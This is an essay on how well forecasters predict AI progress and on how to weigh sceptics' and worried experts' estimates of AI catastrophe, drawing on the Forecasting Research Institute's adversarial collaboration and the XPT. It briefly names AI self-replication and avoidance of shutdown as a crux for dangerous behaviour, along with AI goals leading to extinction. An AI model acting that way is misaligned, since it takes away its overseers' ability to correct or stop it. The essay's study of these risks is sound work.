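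People who are very worried about AI can forecast its progress well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine learning research, but too high on one of software repair and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity.

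They did worse outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. This last error is probably the most relevant, because an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on how the public and governments react as well as on test scores.

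Participants who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey gives no reason to favor either fast or slow views of AI. People with very fast forecasts have erred too, by overestimating progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on one measure of coding ability was 0.66 times as fast as the project's published graph had predicted, although that graph contained an error and progress was slightly ahead of the corrected version.

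### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Records like these would resolve more of the disagreement about catastrophe if it were mainly about the next few years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it was, using an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned group. All 22 joined because they held strong views, so their forecasts don't represent any profession. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant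 31.

Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's change was only partly due to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

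The participants also looked for cruxes, which here were questions, usually with answers due by 2030, that would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of those two figures has to equal what she believes today:

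0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, leaving around 95% of their disagreement.

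Much of the disagreement concerned the more distant future. The two groups differed over how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

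The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. Those outcomes included the population halving or human well-being collapsing, so part of the agreement comes from a broader definition. Still, the sceptics did not dismiss the risk, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The two groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. A demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour would probably do more to persuade a sceptical chemist than another theoretical argument. She might also listen to her colleagues, because whether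 their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups.

### From three years to the rest of the century

A good record on AI test scores bears on how fast AI will improve, but the two groups of 11 disagreed at least as much about what would happen afterwards. Both thought that AI would exceed human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. If a catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the chance of one given that such AI arrives is roughly

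concerned: 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

sceptics: 0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%.

The first figure is about 170 times the second, though this ratio is rough because it divides one group median by another. Accuracy about the speed of progress still matters because faster progress would make 2045 look more plausible than 2450. But even a perfect record on benchmarks would leave most of that factor of 170 unexplained.

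Short-range contests also reward people who expect little to change. The no-change algorithm did well in the XPT partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster could do well on nearly every three-year question by always betting against a sudden break with the past, but the two sides disagree about whether AI will cause one.

Karger and colleagues have a different reason for doubting long-range forecasts. In the XPT, people strongly convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The extreme forecasts could also arise without this bias, because anyone who sincerely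 expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 should give low numbers for 2030 and high ones for 2100. The mistakes about other people's forecasts are harder to explain without it. But the same concern applies to superforecasters, who don't face embarrassment in 2100 either.

Time won't settle the matter. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be around to congratulate the pessimists. If it doesn't, the result will barely distinguish between the groups. The XPT's superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance and its AI experts 3%, so they gave survival 99.62% and 97%. The ratio is

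99.62 / 97 ≈ 1.03.

If a person now thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right, 78 years without an extinction would raise the probability they assign to the superforecasters being right only from 50% to 50.7%. Forecasters normally prove themselves over many similar events, but a forecast about extinction this century can be tested only once.

Forecasts of intermediate events can be scored, but they help us judge which group to trust only if the groups disagree. The XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. LEAP's question about a major harm event is less useful for comparing the groups because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, though we would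 learn a lot about the danger from the outcome.

METR's tests are better than most economic indicators because they check for the behaviour that worried people fear. In the adversarial collaboration, near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. Pollsters who survey biologists or physicists about extinction could include a few questions like METR's, with deadlines of one to five years, and later score the answers. Nobody has forecasts that can be scored this way for most outside scientists today.

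### Whose estimates deserve weight?

The case for generalist forecasters is their track record. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the analysis found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and the forecasts were made hours to years ahead, not decades. The most serious problem with relying on superforecasters about AI is that it was the subject on which they were furthest off in the XPT.

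AI specialists know how the systems work, and their forecasts on the XPT's AI questions were more accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also argues that research progress in many fields, from computer hardware to genomics, has been regular enough over long periods for experts to extrapolate. But whether a capable AI would cause mass death depends in large part on questions outside AI specialists' expertise, such as whether a government would shut down a dangerous system or how a society would cope with an epidemic.

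Critics often add that specialists exaggerate the danger because it makes their work seem important. I don't find this convincing, and neither does a participant in the online discussion

*Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the argument is easy to reverse. People who build AI might equally play down the danger because they like to think they are developing something wonderful.

Outside scientists have expertise in the later steps. A biologist knows what it takes to grow and spread a pathogen, and an economist knows how slowly firms adopt new machines. Most of them also have less to gain or lose from AI than the people who build it. But nobody has published a score for their AI forecasts, and specialists' records in their own fields are mixed. The XPT's experts were too optimistic about hydrogen, and virologists badly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory. Outside scientists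 may also have taken some of their estimates from AI specialists.

Each group deserves more weight on the part of the problem it knows. AI specialists and simple trend lines are better guides to how fast AI will improve, biologists to whether a particular attack would work, and generalists to how often predicted disasters fail to happen. No group has earned extra weight on the overall probability of catastrophe.

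For many decisions, the exact weights matter fairly little. Averaging the XPT's three medians for AI extinction by 2100 (0.38% from superforecasters, 2% from specialists in other risks and 3% from AI experts) gives about 1.8%. Giving superforecasters half the weight and splitting the rest equally lowers this to 1.4%. With the rest still split equally, getting below 1% requires giving superforecasters more than 70% of the weight, which is hard to justify when their overall accuracy was about the same as the experts'.
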